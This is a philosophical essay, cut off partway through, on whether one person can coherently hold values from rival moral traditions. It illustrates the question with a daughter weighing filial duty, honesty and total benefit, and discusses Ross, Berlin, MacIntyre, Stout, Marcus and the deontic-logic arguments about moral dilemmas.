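# Can one agent coherently hold values from incompatible moral traditions?

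## The question and the terms it needs

A person may take filial duty (the duty to look after one's parents) from Confucian ethics, a rule against lying from Immanuel Kant, and a concern for everyone's total welfare from utilitarianism. These values usually don't conflict, but sometimes they favour different acts, which raises the question of whether someone who holds all three has a coherent outlook.

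Both ethics and decision theory bear on this question, but writers in the two fields often mean different things by "coherence". In ethics, Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that ordinary morality contains several basic duties with no common source, and the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin later made the conflict of ultimate values a theme of political thought. Economists and decision theorists worked out exact conditions under which a person's preferences fit together.

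An agent is anyone who can compare options and act on the comparison. In this report, the agent is a single person. A value is a consideration that an agent treats as a standing reason to favour some options over others. The word is neutral between moral theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out. For a deontologist, who sees morality as a set of principles, a value may be a principle such as honesty. For a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, it is a good such as friendship or knowledge. Virtue ethicists, who study how a person should be, are interested in both. A moral tradition is a body of moral practices, concepts and standards of argument that people hand down and debate over generations. The definition includes debate because people within a tradition, such as Confucians or utilitarians, disagree with each other.

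### Mei's three options

Mei works under contract at a clinic near her father's home, and her father has fallen ill. She can nurse him at home (H). She can keep her contract (K), though the clinic has a replacement ready and its patients would do as well without her. Or she can take a relief post abroad (R), where her work would help many people. To get leave for H she would have to hand in a false medical certificate. R breaks the contract too, but openly. Scored out of 10 on each of her values, the options look like this:

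| Value | H: nurse her father | K: keep the contract | R: relief post abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filial duty | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Honesty and promises | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Total benefit | 4 | 0 | 10 |

K gets a 6 for filial duty because the clinic is close enough for Mei to check on her father. R gets a 4 for honesty because Mei would break a promise but would not lie. The numbers are only illustrative, and many philosophers would object to assigning them at all.

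Mei knows the relevant facts, so more information about the clinic or the relief post would not resolve her difficulty. Philosophers usually build their cases so that the agent knows the facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes. In the trolley problem, for example, it is certain that one person will die if Abe turns the trolley and that five will die if Abe does not. This certainty is artificial, but it separates conflict between values from ignorance of the facts.

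### How traditions can be incompatible

The mildest incompatibility is when two principles give different verdicts in a particular case. Ross imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then getting a chance to help the victims of a serious accident. Keeping promises and relieving distress are both sound principles, and they don't contradict each other, but nobody could act on both in this situation. If the accident had happened on another day, there would be no conflict. The conflict in Mei's table also depends on circumstances like these, because R would do well on two of her three values if the relief post were in her father's street.

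Principles can also contradict each other outright. Kant, as Ross reads him, held that duties such as telling the truth and keeping promises may never be broken to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Someone who accepts both theories believes that a lie told to relieve distress is always wrong, and also that it is right whenever it does the most good. These beliefs contradict each other even if the agent never has occasion to tell such a lie, and even though followers of Kant and of Moore would condemn most of the same lies. Good judgement in particular cases can't remove the contradiction, so the agent has to give up or amend one of the principles.

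In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin gives a more everyday example. One person believes in always telling the truth, another thinks the truth can be too painful and destructive, and discussion may never bring them to agree. Berlin adds that values can also clash within one person, and that such a clash doesn't imply that some of them are true and others false. This is plausible for Berlin's examples of justice and mercy, because caring about one doesn't mean denying the other. It is much less plausible for "always tell the truth" and "sometimes lie", because they cannot both be correct.

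Conflicting principles may rest on contradictory beliefs about the world. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, the closing part of the lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin (1958) held that people's moral, religious and aesthetic values depend on their conception of what human beings are and what they need. Such conceptions change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* give two examples of basic concepts that did not last: the view that everything in nature exists for a purpose which defines it, and the view that human beings are wholly different from animals. If one ethics derives the proper use of the body from the body's natural purpose, and the adherents of another deny that nature has purposes, the two involve incompatible views of the world. Evidence matters to this sort of dispute in a way that it does not matter to Mei's. An agent who gives up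 the belief may find that the value depended on it, or that the value can be held without it.

### One value, several values, or doubt

Values can conflict even within a single tradition. Monists hold that there is one ultimate value and that everything else matters because it contributes to it. Pluralists hold that there are several, none of which can be reduced to another or to some "supervalue". Many utilitarians are monists, with happiness or well-being as the single value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant can also count as a monist, since on one reading all his other principles derive from a single one. Two of Mei's three sources are therefore monist theories on a common reading. She can borrow a value from each, but not the claim that it is the only basic one.

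Ross, the standard pluralist, lists the basic duties as fidelity, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Fidelity covers truthfulness as well as promises because, he thinks, anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. Being someone's child also creates a duty. Ross calls all of these *prima facie* duties. Each gives an act a tendency to be right, and would settle the matter if nothing else of moral weight were present, but whether the act is the agent's actual duty depends on its whole nature. All three of Mei's values have a place in a single English moral theory from 1930, so her trouble cannot come merely from having mixed traditions.

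Ross's theory has no formula for ranking the duties. The agent studies the situation until she forms a considered opinion that one duty is more pressing than the rest. Ross answered the complaint that this gives no principle for deciding by pointing out that Moore's followers have the same problem. When they must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, he said, they too have only an opinion about which is the greater good.

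Berlin's pluralism is more pessimistic than Ross's. Berlin held that people face choices between ends that are "equally ultimate", and that realising some means sacrificing others. Ross thought that an omniscient agent would see which act was right, but Berlin thought clear-cut and certain answers were impossible in principle, even among wholly good and rational people. Neither position is relativism, because pluralists claim that there are several genuine values, not that all value systems are equally true.

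Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* distinguishes weak from strong pluralism. Weak pluralists believe that several properties make things good, such as being pleasant or being beautiful, but that goodness itself is a single quality. Strong pluralists believe that there are several kinds of goodness, none of which can be analysed in terms of another. A weak pluralist can still ask which of Mei's options contains the most goodness, while strong pluralists typically reject the question because they see no common measure.

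Monism has simplicity in its favour, and a monist can accept many different values in everyday life as long as they all derive from one source. A utilitarian might advise people to decide as though promises and parents mattered in themselves, if people who think that way do more good. So a monist and a pluralist may act alike for years while disagreeing about why their acts are right.

Holding several values is also different from being unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill and colleagues model such a person as dividing her credence, or degree of belief, among moral theories, for example 0.6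 in a demanding theory and 0.4 in a lenient one.

More confidence in one moral theory means less in its rivals. Values differ in this respect, since Mei can come to care more about honesty without caring any less about her father. She could be certain that all three of her values are genuine and still not know what to do. Someone with several values may also be uncertain how much each one weighs. In MacAskill and colleagues' model, a "theory" can stand for a single moral consideration, so some of their formal tools also apply to Mei.

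### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists describe an agent's rankings with one basic relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≿. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines three further relations from it:

- strict preference for X over Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not;
- indifference between X and Y: both hold;
- a preferential gap between X and Y: neither holds.

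Most people strictly prefer a dry seat on a train to a wet one. A shopper is indifferent between two identical cartons of milk at the same price, but would prefer either one if it were a penny cheaper.

Gustafsson's example of a gap is an apple and an orange, which someone may be unable to compare because their qualities are so different. Suppose the grocer raises the price of the apple by a penny. The more expensive apple is a souring of the original, meaning that it is slightly worse in one respect and the same in all others. The shopper prefers the cheaper apple to the more expensive one, but may still have no preference between the more expensive apple and the orange. If the shopper had been indifferent between the original apple and the orange, they would now prefer the orange. Gustafsson makes this resistance to small changes part of the definition of a gap. Otherwise, one could relabel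 every case of indifference as a gap with no change in the agent's choices.

Gustafsson also reports a case from the economist Robert Aumann. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is the likely result, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. Between the two, there may be a range of probabilities over which this person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, rather than an exact probability at which the preference flips. Jean-Paul Sartre's choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country has the same structure with far more at stake, and it is close to Mei's choice between H and R. If a slightly better salary abroad would still leave her with no preference, she has a gap and is not indifferent.

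### What "coherent" can mean

A set of principles is coherent when all of them, and the beliefs about the world they rest on, can be true together. "Keep your promises unless you have a stronger reason not to" and "relieve distress unless you have a stronger reason not to" are coherent in this sense, but Kant's exceptionless rule and Moore's single duty are not.

Preferences are coherent when they fit into an order, and decision theorists state the exact conditions as axioms. Gustafsson gives an example, set in 1955, of preferences that don't fit. Someone whom a university has offered a full professorship at $5,000 would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, for the extra money. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for only slightly less pay. For the same reason, they prefer the full professorship at $5,000 to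 the associate professorship. Each preference is understandable, but together they form a circle, so the three jobs can't be put in order.

Coherence can also apply to choices over time, which should not defeat each other. In the story, the dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts, and after three exchanges the new professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. This is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson counts the loss against the agent's rationality only if the agent knows the whole series in advance, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. The dean's profit is evidence that the professor's preferences are at fault, but faulty preferences and self-defeating choices can occur separately. Someone with circular preferences may never be offered such trades, and someone whose preferences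 are consistent on Monday and again on Tuesday may still change them overnight and pay to undo Monday's choice.

A person's character can also be unified or divided. Berlin wrote that people's basic moral categories guide their choices between ultimate values because those categories are part of their sense of identity. If so, Mei could rank her three options completely and without circularity, nurse her father, and still not recognise herself in the woman who handed in the certificate. Someone else may live contentedly with contradictory principles. Mei may therefore be coherent in one of these senses and not in another.

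### What the scores assume

K has the highest total in Mei's table, with 16 points against 14 each for H and R, but any of the three options can win without changing the order within any row. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish ordinal scales, on which only the order of the options carries information, from interval scales, on which the relative sizes of the differences do too. If the honesty scores are ordinal, R's 4 could be a 9, because K would still come first and H last. R would then win with 19. If the scores form interval scales, that change isn't allowed, but the unit of each row is still arbitrary. Doubling the filial row to 20, 12 and 0 gives H 24 points, K 22 and R 14.

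To block such changes, someone would have to say how much filial duty is worth how much honesty, and it is disputed whether anyone can. According to *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, such a comparison seems impossible between utilitarianism and Kantianism, whose notions of value differ radically, but sensible between two utilitarian accounts of well-being. Berlin rejected the idea of a single scale because it would turn moral decisions into calculations a slide rule could do. Ross assumed that goodness comes in definite amounts, though nobody can measure them exactly. He used invented figures to argue that if keeping a promise to one person produces 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, the extra unit does not justify breaking it. Mei's scores are also invented figures, which show how a conflict is structured but don't measure anything.

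They also assume that Mei took something weaker than a full theory from each tradition. On Kant's theory as Ross reads it, R would not earn a 4. Breaking a promise to relieve distress is simply wrong, and so is the false certificate, so only K remains. On the theory that only total benefit counts, only R is right. An agent who accepted both theories would contradict herself whatever her table contained. Mei's rows instead record a regard for honesty that comes in degrees and a regard for total benefit that other values can outweigh. A strict Kantian might well deny that the value in her second row is Kant's at all.

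## Can a value be separated from the tradition it came from?

The strict Kantian complains that Mei has kept the name of a value but changed what it means. Alasdair MacIntyre (2007) makes a similar complaint about modern morality as a whole in *After Virtue*, first published in 1981. The book opens with an imaginary catastrophe in which rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Much later, people try to revive science from torn books, bits of theories and instruments nobody knows how to use. They argue about relativity and phlogiston, and their children recite parts of the periodic table. None of this is science, because the beliefs and methods that gave the words their meaning have been lost. MacIntyre hypothesizes that moral language is in the same condition.

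If that is right, the pieces of morality Mei has collected may have lost too much of their meaning for her to use them to compare her options.

### The argument that fragments cannot be weighed

MacIntyre's case against mixed moralities has four steps:

1. A moral concept gets its sense from the practices of a tradition and from that tradition's view of what human life is for.
2. Modern people use fragments of several traditions without the practices and beliefs that once surrounded them.
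3. Nobody can rationally weigh these fragments against each other, because they make different kinds of claim.
4. So nobody can settle an argument that rests on them.

MacIntyre uses the word "taboo" to illustrate how a concept can lose its sense. English sailors on Captain Cook's third voyage asked why Polynesian men and women were not allowed to eat together. The islanders said it was taboo, but could tell them little about what that meant. MacIntyre infers that the islanders no longer understood the word themselves. Following the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas, he suggests that such rules begin as part of a worldview and look arbitrary once people have forgotten it. Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819, with little social consequence.

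MacIntyre thinks European morality lost its background in a similar way. The anthropologist James Laidlaw (2016), in *Can We Be Both Modern and Virtuous?*, summarises his argument. For Aristotle and the medieval Christians who followed him, morality was the way for people to get from what they are to what they would be if they fulfilled their purpose. Enlightenment philosophers gave up the idea of a human purpose but kept most of the rules, and tried to derive them from human nature as it is. MacIntyre holds that all these attempts failed and that their failure was inevitable.

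MacIntyre's evidence that we cannot weigh the fragments against each other comes from public debate. Some people argue that modern wars cannot spare the innocent, so no modern war is just. Others argue that only a country ready to fight can deter its enemies. Each conclusion follows from its premises, but one side starts from justice and innocence and the other from success and survival. MacIntyre traces the first side's idea of justice to Aristotle, and the case for deterrence through Bismarck and Clausewitz to Machiavelli. He finds the same pattern in disputes about abortion and about private schools and medicine.

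He calls the rival premises "incommensurable", a term he adapts from the philosophy of science. He means that their concepts differ so much that people have no shared standard for deciding between them. This is a stronger claim than saying that the premises lack a common unit of measurement. Two art teachers have no unit of beauty, but they may still share standards for judging a portrait.

The argument applies to individuals too. MacIntyre says that if people have no reasons that could convince an opponent, they seem to have had none when they made up their own minds. Mei would think she had weighed her father against her contract when she had just picked one. According to emotivism, a twentieth-century theory of ethics, moral judgements only express feelings or attitudes. MacIntyre rejects this as an account of what moral words mean, but thinks it describes how modern people use them.

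### Practices and whole lives

MacIntyre uses the ideas of practice, narrative and tradition to explain what an intact morality would look like. A practice is a complex cooperative activity with goods of its own, such as farming, medicine or chess. He imagines giving a child sweets for playing chess and more sweets for winning. A child who cares only about the sweets has every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. If the child comes to care about the skill and imagination that chess demands, cheating becomes pointless. Sweets are external to chess because there are other ways to get them. The skill is an internal good because people can achieve it only by playing chess or a game very like it. On MacIntyre's first definition, virtues are the acquired qualities that enable people to achieve internal goods.

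Practices can compete for a person's time and loyalty. MacIntyre counts making and sustaining families and clinics as practices, so Mei takes part in at least two. She learns what good care for patients is through her work, and what it is to be a good daughter through life with her father. She does not learn from either practice how much of her life to give to the other.

MacIntyre thinks she needs to see her life as a whole to do that. Human actions make sense only in light of the agent's purposes, and purposes aim at some future. A nurse who fills in a form at midnight may be finishing her shift or hiding a mistake, and an observer can tell which only by knowing what came before and what she is trying to do. Laidlaw explains that, on this view, people can decide what to do only if they have some idea of the story they are part of. They form such stories with the help of a tradition's roles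 and standards, and its continuing debate about the goods its practices aim at.

MacIntyre is right that medicine alone cannot rank medicine against family. But Mei could tell an intelligible story of her life as the daughter who came home, as the colleague people could rely on, or as the relief worker who went where she was most useful. The need for a unified story rules out choices she cannot connect with the rest of her life, but it may leave all three options open. Nor does it follow from that need that everything in the story has to come from one tradition.

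According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, MacIntyre grew up with a Gaelic culture of farmers, fishermen and storytellers and a modern culture of theories, and embraced the values of both. In the 1950s he was a Protestant and a Marxist, and he kept his religious belief apart from the rest of his work by arguing that such belief was exempt from rational examination. He later rejected this position as "false and dangerous", wrote as an atheist, and eventually returned to Christianity as a follower of Thomas Aquinas. Some of these beliefs contradict each other, but this is still recognisably one person's life, so a life can have narrative unity even if its principles were not consistent at every stage.

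### Does a value lose its meaning when it moves?

*After Virtue* gives good evidence that a value need not depend on a single tradition. MacIntyre writes that Lutheran pietists taught their children, including Kant, to tell everyone the truth whatever the consequences. Traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell strangers the truth, for fear of witchcraft. Many other people learn to lie to an elderly great-aunt about her hat. MacIntyre treats these as different codes of one virtue, truthfulness, which people need wherever they cooperate in practices. If he is right, the meaning of honesty does not come entirely from Kant or any other single source. The traditions differ over who is owed the truth and when one may withhold it.

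Mei may have learned much of her honesty at the clinic, where her colleagues have to rely on medical records. She can see, without having read Kant, that a false certificate would break a standard of her profession.

The taboo case is weaker evidence than it looks. MacIntyre admits that his explanation is speculative, and the sailors may simply have asked the wrong people or misunderstood the answers. Even if he is right about Polynesia, Mei is in a different position. Having learned filial duty by being a daughter, she can explain who owes it to whom, what counts as neglect, and why a phone call at New Year is not enough. She still has the practice, though she may have lost the view of the universe that once went with it.

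MacIntyre's inference that people who cannot convince others lack good reasons is also doubtful, and his own later position counts against it. In the prologue he added in 2007, he grants that Aristotelians cannot prove their view superior in terms that Kantians or utilitarians would accept. He adds that the followers of a defeated tradition may be unable to see that it has lost. He still believes that Aristotelians have good reasons for their view, so he cannot hold that a good reason must be able to persuade every opponent. He could reply that Aristotelians have their tradition's standards for telling good reasons from bad ones, while Mei has three sets of standards and no way to decide which to use. That reply succeeds only if a person cannot learn to reason well by more than one set.

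### Learning a second tradition

MacIntyre thinks a person can learn to think like a convinced follower of a rival tradition, and must do so before judging it. He calls this acquiring a "second first language", a phrase Quirk takes up in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*. People learn a first language by living among its speakers, without translating each word from another language, and MacIntyre wants them to learn a second morality in much the same way. They can then ask which problems the rival tradition has failed to solve by its own standards, and whether their own tradition explains the failure.

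A Confucian who learned utilitarianism this way might notice that utilitarians have trouble explaining, in their own terms, why people should take special care of their own parents. A utilitarian who learned Confucian ethics might notice that Confucians have similar trouble explaining why people should care about distant strangers. MacIntyre thinks one side can rationally win such a comparison even without a neutral standard, so he denies that he is a relativist. He also accepts that the comparison may have no winner, and that traditions may coexist for very long periods without anyone attempting it.

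MacIntyre's main example of two traditions combining is Aquinas's work in the thirteenth century. Aristotle had described the human good as an excellent life in a political community. Augustine held that no earthly life could satisfy human beings, who have their end in God and cannot reach it without God's help. Aquinas kept much of Aristotle's account of the virtues, added faith, hope and charity, and directed them all towards a final end beyond this life. Laidlaw mentions two other fusions that MacIntyre describes, one between rival conceptions of justice in ancient Greece and one between Calvinism and older legal traditions in Scotland.

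*Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) gives MacIntyre's three conditions for successfully repairing a tradition. The new account has to solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why the old account was open to that problem, and fit both the solution and the explanation into the tradition's larger history. A repair therefore takes more than combining two lists of virtues. Even Aquinas's success was far from obvious at the time. Condemnations at Paris and Oxford in 1277 covered some of his teachings along with other Aristotelian ones, and his critic John Duns Scotus and then William of Ockham set the questions for the generations that followed.

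The example counts against a simple ban on mixing values from rival traditions, since they can end up in one system. Mei has no such system, but Aquinas did not start with one either. He had to take Aristotle and Augustine seriously before he could reconcile them. If it were irrational to hold values from both before reconciling them, nobody could rationally have begun the work. An unreconciled mixture can therefore be a reasonable stage of enquiry, at least for someone who notices its conflicts and is willing to revise it.

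### Stout's defence of borrowing

Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion, gives a more cheerful account of mixed moralities in *Ethics after Babel* (1988), which he describes as a "philosophy of moral diversity". He compares moral thinking to *bricolage*, French for making things out of whatever is at hand. People who lack a concept they need can take one from another moral vocabulary and fit it in with their own.

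Stout's argument that this is possible rests on Donald Davidson's philosophy of language, as Quirk explains. To interpret unfamiliar sounds as a language, a translator has to work out what the speakers believe. Suppose the translator renders a word as "parent" and then finds the speakers saying that parents grow on trees and taste best in autumn. The translator should conclude that the word means "fruit", because a translation that makes people wrong about nearly everything is probably a bad one. If that holds generally, the speakers of two languages must share many beliefs before anyone can recognise both as languages. Stout concludes that no two moralities can be completely closed to each other, so nobody can say in advance that a disagreement between them cannot be settled.

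Quirk accepts the argument about translation but thinks that Stout expects too much from it. People can agree that slavery is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular labour contract amounts to slavery. To settle that, they need either more specific shared principles or shared skill in applying general ones. Drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Quirk argues that such skill consists largely of habits that people acquire by living and working together, and that no list of beliefs could replace it. He says it is an empirical question whether modern societies have enough of this skill. His own evidence, which he calls anecdotal, includes a study of corporate managers who set aside their private morality at work and did what the boss wanted.

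Fow (1991), in *Could Horace Talk with the Hebrews?*, takes a position between MacIntyre and Stout. He disagrees with MacIntyre about how much agreement translation needs, and with Stout about the thin idea of the good that Stout thinks liberal societies share.

Davidson's argument gives Mei good reason to think she can understand filial duty even if she did not grow up in a Confucian household. But knowing what the words mean is not enough to know, for instance, when a daughter's visits have become too rare. For that she needs practice, or advice from people who have had it. Quirk objects that the two sides of a public dispute may lack a shared background of skills. This objection is weaker against one person who has acquired both sets of skills, and Quirk allows that a second moral language may complement the first.

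### Where MacIntyre stands

Laidlaw's main objection is that MacIntyre's theory cannot account for MacIntyre's own understanding of morality. If modern people no longer understand moral concepts, MacIntyre shouldn't understand them either, and he never explains why he is an exception. His readers should also be unable to follow him. When he presents managers and therapists as manipulators, he relies on readers to think that manipulation is worse than honest persuasion, although his theory implies that modern people no longer see what is wrong with it. He also explains internal goods with examples his readers already know, such as chess and portrait painting.

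MacIntyre and his defenders answer that somebody inside a failing outlook can come to see its failure. *After Virtue* says that people have lost their understanding of morality "very largely, if not entirely". In the 2007 prologue, MacIntyre counts himself among the inhabitants of modernity, but he also writes that ordinary people keep renewing the tradition of the virtues in families, schools and clinics. According to Lutz, when a person's experience stops making sense, they look for a larger account that explains both their earlier beliefs and why those beliefs misled them. One of MacIntyre's examples is Vasily Grossman, who began as a compliant Soviet writer and became a witness against Soviet tyranny.

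This answer works, but it weakens the claim that modern people have only fragments. If the virtues survive in families and clinics, Mei could have learned them there, since she spends her days in both.

Laidlaw also argues that liberalism can be a tradition in MacIntyre's own sense. MacIntyre uses "liberalism" to mean the outlook, shared by many conservatives, that treats society as made up of independent individuals who each choose their own idea of a good life. Liberals have argued with one another for centuries, and some, such as Hume and Berlin, were well aware of their place in history. Laidlaw finds MacIntyre inconsistent because MacIntyre occasionally calls liberalism a tradition but more often denies that it is one. Lutz, however, notes that *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, the 1988 sequel to *After Virtue*, examines liberalism as one of four traditions. A review of *After Virtue*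 in The New York Review of Books says that accepting a plurality of moral principles is itself a common ethos of liberal societies.

If liberalism is a tradition, someone who grew up in a liberal society and also believes in filial duty draws on two working traditions, as Aquinas did. That is a much better position than having only fragments of several traditions that no longer work.

### What Mei takes and what she leaves

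Mei can adopt a value without adopting a particular justification for why it gives her a reason to act. For example, she can treat her father's illness as a reason to be with him, and at least three justifications would support her doing so. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, devotion to one's parents is the root of humane conduct in general. A follower of Ross could appeal to gratitude for the care her father gave her. A utilitarian could argue that more people get good care when each family looks after its own.

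In ordinary circumstances all three support looking after him. They come apart in unusual ones:

| Justification | If her father had abandoned her as a child | If a hired nurse would look after him just as well |
|---|---|---|
| Confucian devotion | The duty remains | She still owes him respect and attention of her own |
| Gratitude | She owes him little or nothing | She still owes him something in return |
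| Total benefit | It depends only on how much good she can do | She may be free to go abroad |

Classical texts support the Confucian answers. Mencius, a later Confucian, praises the legendary king Shun for staying devoted to a father who had tried to kill him. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that feeding one's parents without respect is not enough, since people also feed their dogs and horses.

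MacIntyre is right, then, that a value loses something when people separate it from its source. People use the justification for a duty to work out how far it extends and when it lapses. If Mei has adopted the value without its justification, she will have to use her own judgement in unusual cases, and two people who believe in filial duty may judge those cases differently.

Her beliefs can still be consistent, as long as she drops any theory's claim to be the only source of duty. Suppose she thinks her father's need gives her a reason to act that does not depend on total welfare. She then can't consistently justify helping people abroad by the utilitarian claim that all reasons come from total welfare, but she can still believe total welfare gives her one reason among others. She can also accept several justifications for the same value if they are compatible, as gratitude and Confucian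 devotion might be.

People in a tradition have often adjusted its values to each other over generations, and someone who takes those values one at a time loses the adjustments. In another passage of the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that uprightness is found in doing so. Confucians disagree about how far this applies, and it may not cover a false medical certificate, but it does let filial duty shape what honesty requires. Mei took her honesty from elsewhere, so for her the certificate is a lie whoever it helps.

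## Conflicting duties and logical consistency

If Mei believes that she ought to nurse her father and ought not to lie, her principles may seem to contradict each other. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such conflicts make a set of duties inconsistent.

### Sartre's student and Sophie's choice

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the pupil wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her one consolation. Anything he did for her was sure to help, whereas if he set out for England, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre says the pupil was hesitating "between two kinds of morality", one of personal devotion and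 one that was wider in scope but less certain.

Sartre thought that no doctrine could settle whether his pupil should stay with his mother or leave to join the fight. Christians tell people to love their neighbour, but not whether to put a mother or a fellow fighter first. Kantians tell people to treat others as ends and never as mere means. If the pupil stayed, he risked using those who fought on his behalf as means, and if he left, he risked doing the same to his mother. He couldn't go by the strength of his feelings either, because he could prove that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

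According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, some people think the pupil was only uncertain about the consequences. They think that if he had known he would help to defeat the Germans, his duty to fight would have taken priority. But Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, knows the consequences. A guard at a Nazi camp tells her that one of her two children will be killed and that she must pick which. If she refuses, both will die. A single principle, that parents must protect their children, gives her equally strong reasons to save each child. So duties can conflict within one tradition, and even under one principle.

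A conflict of duties is a moral dilemma only if the agent ought to do each of two acts, cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind doesn't qualify, because preventing harm is clearly more important than returning the weapon. Ross saw that ranking moral principles in a fixed order is implausible, since a promise can be very important and the harm that breaking it would prevent very slight. Such a ranking also wouldn't remove every dilemma. Sophie must choose which of her two children to save, and the same principle requires her to save each of them.

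### Marcus's test

In 1980 the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) notes that this mirrors the usual definition for sentences, which are consistent if they could all be true together. Marcus rejected a stricter standard, which counts a moral code as inconsistent if there is even one possible situation in which someone can't meet all its demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024) reports that she thought no code could meet that standard, because even a code with one principle can produce a case like Sophie's.

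Mei's duties pass Marcus's test because they conflict only in some circumstances, including hers. If clinics always gave family leave on request and relief work were always close to home, she could look after her father, be honest and help many people.

Other pairs of rules cannot both be obeyed in any possible world. In *Problems of the Self*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams mentions someone who thinks that blood sports are wrong as such and that one ought to go foxhunting. Rules from two traditions can clash in the same way. Confucian ritual texts prescribe animal sacrifices to the ancestors, while the first Buddhist precept is not to kill living creatures. No one could fulfill both a duty to slaughter an animal for the ancestors every year and a duty never to kill an animal.

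This pair fails because one of its rules requires people to act. Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, points out that a person can obey any number of absolute prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Kant's rule against lying and the Buddhist rule against killing can therefore never conflict, however strict they are. Dilemmas between absolute rules are possible only if it can also be absolutely wrong to let something happen. Rajczi thinks most people who deny that dilemmas exist assume it can't be, and he finds no good argument for that assumption. If filial duty absolutely forbade letting a parent go without one's care, it could conflict with an absolute rule against lying.

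Marcus's test shows only whether people could obey a set of rules together in some possible world, not whether the theories behind the rules could all be true. "Never lie" and "always do the most good" pass because people could follow both in a world where lies never did any good, even though Kant's theory, which supports the first rule, contradicts Moore's, which supports the second.

### The argument from transfer

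Even if the rules are consistent, a dilemma may lead to a contradiction when combined with general principles about duty. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, supplies two arguments of this kind. Write O(A) for "the agent ought, all things considered, to do A", and let A be staying with the mother and B joining the Free French. One argument then goes like this:

1. The student ought to stay: O(A).
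2. He ought to join: O(B).
3. He cannot do both, so if he joins, he necessarily does not stay.
4. Transfer: if doing one thing necessitates another, and an agent ought to do the one, the agent ought to do the other too.
5. So he ought not to stay: O(not-A). (From 2, 3 and 4.)
6. Deontic consistency: if O(A), then not O(not-A).
7. So it is not the case that he ought not to stay. (From 1 and 6.)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Anyone who thinks the student is in a dilemma has to reject transfer or deontic consistency.

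Most reject transfer, which faces a well-known difficulty in the paradox of the Good Samaritan. A passer-by ought to bandage the victim of a robbery, and nobody can do that unless a robbery has taken place, so transfer seems to imply that the robbery ought to have taken place. Williams has a different objection. The argument replaces "joining" with "not staying" because they come to the same thing in these circumstances, and he doubts that an "ought" statement always stays true after such a replacement. He also thinks the replacement hides the source of the conflict, since the student has a reason to fight and no separate reason to leave his mother.

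One drawback of rejecting transfer is that people rely on it all the time. If a doctor ought to be in Leeds by nine and only the seven o'clock train will get her there, she ought to take that train. A more modest option is to accept transfer only where the necessity is logical, as standard deontic logic does. The argument would then fail, because only geography and the war prevent the student from doing both. But the doctor's duty to catch the train would need some other explanation.

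Deontic consistency is harder to give up. It follows from two principles that the philosopher David Brink treats as basic: whatever one ought to do is permissible, and no forbidden act is permissible. The logician E. J. Lemmon believed in dilemmas but admitted that without deontic consistency only truisms and paradoxes would be left. According to McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), Lemmon and Bas van Fraassen, another defender of dilemmas, both accept transfer. If they accept it in the form the argument uses, they have to reject deontic consistency. In 1996, Marcus rejected both transfer and deontic consistency because she thought the latter was contrary to the facts of dilemmas.

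### The argument from agglomeration

The other argument starts from the same three claims and has been discussed more:

1. The student ought to stay: O(A).
2. He ought to join: O(B).
3. He cannot do both.
4. Agglomeration: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
5. So he ought to do both. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
6. "Ought" implies "can": if an agent ought to do something, the agent can do it.
7. So it is not the case that he ought to do both. (From 3 and 6.)

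Lemmon and Roger Trigg reject line 6 because they take dilemmas to be counterexamples to it. On their view, the student may have a duty he cannot fulfil. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong offers a reason to reject it that does not depend on dilemmas. Suppose Adams has to leave work by half past four to meet Brown at five, and deliberately stays at his desk. After half past four he can't get there in time, so if "ought" implies "can", he no longer has a duty to be there. This seems too easy a way to escape a duty. But one can keep the principle and still blame Adams, because he broke his duty at half past four, when he could have fulfilled it.

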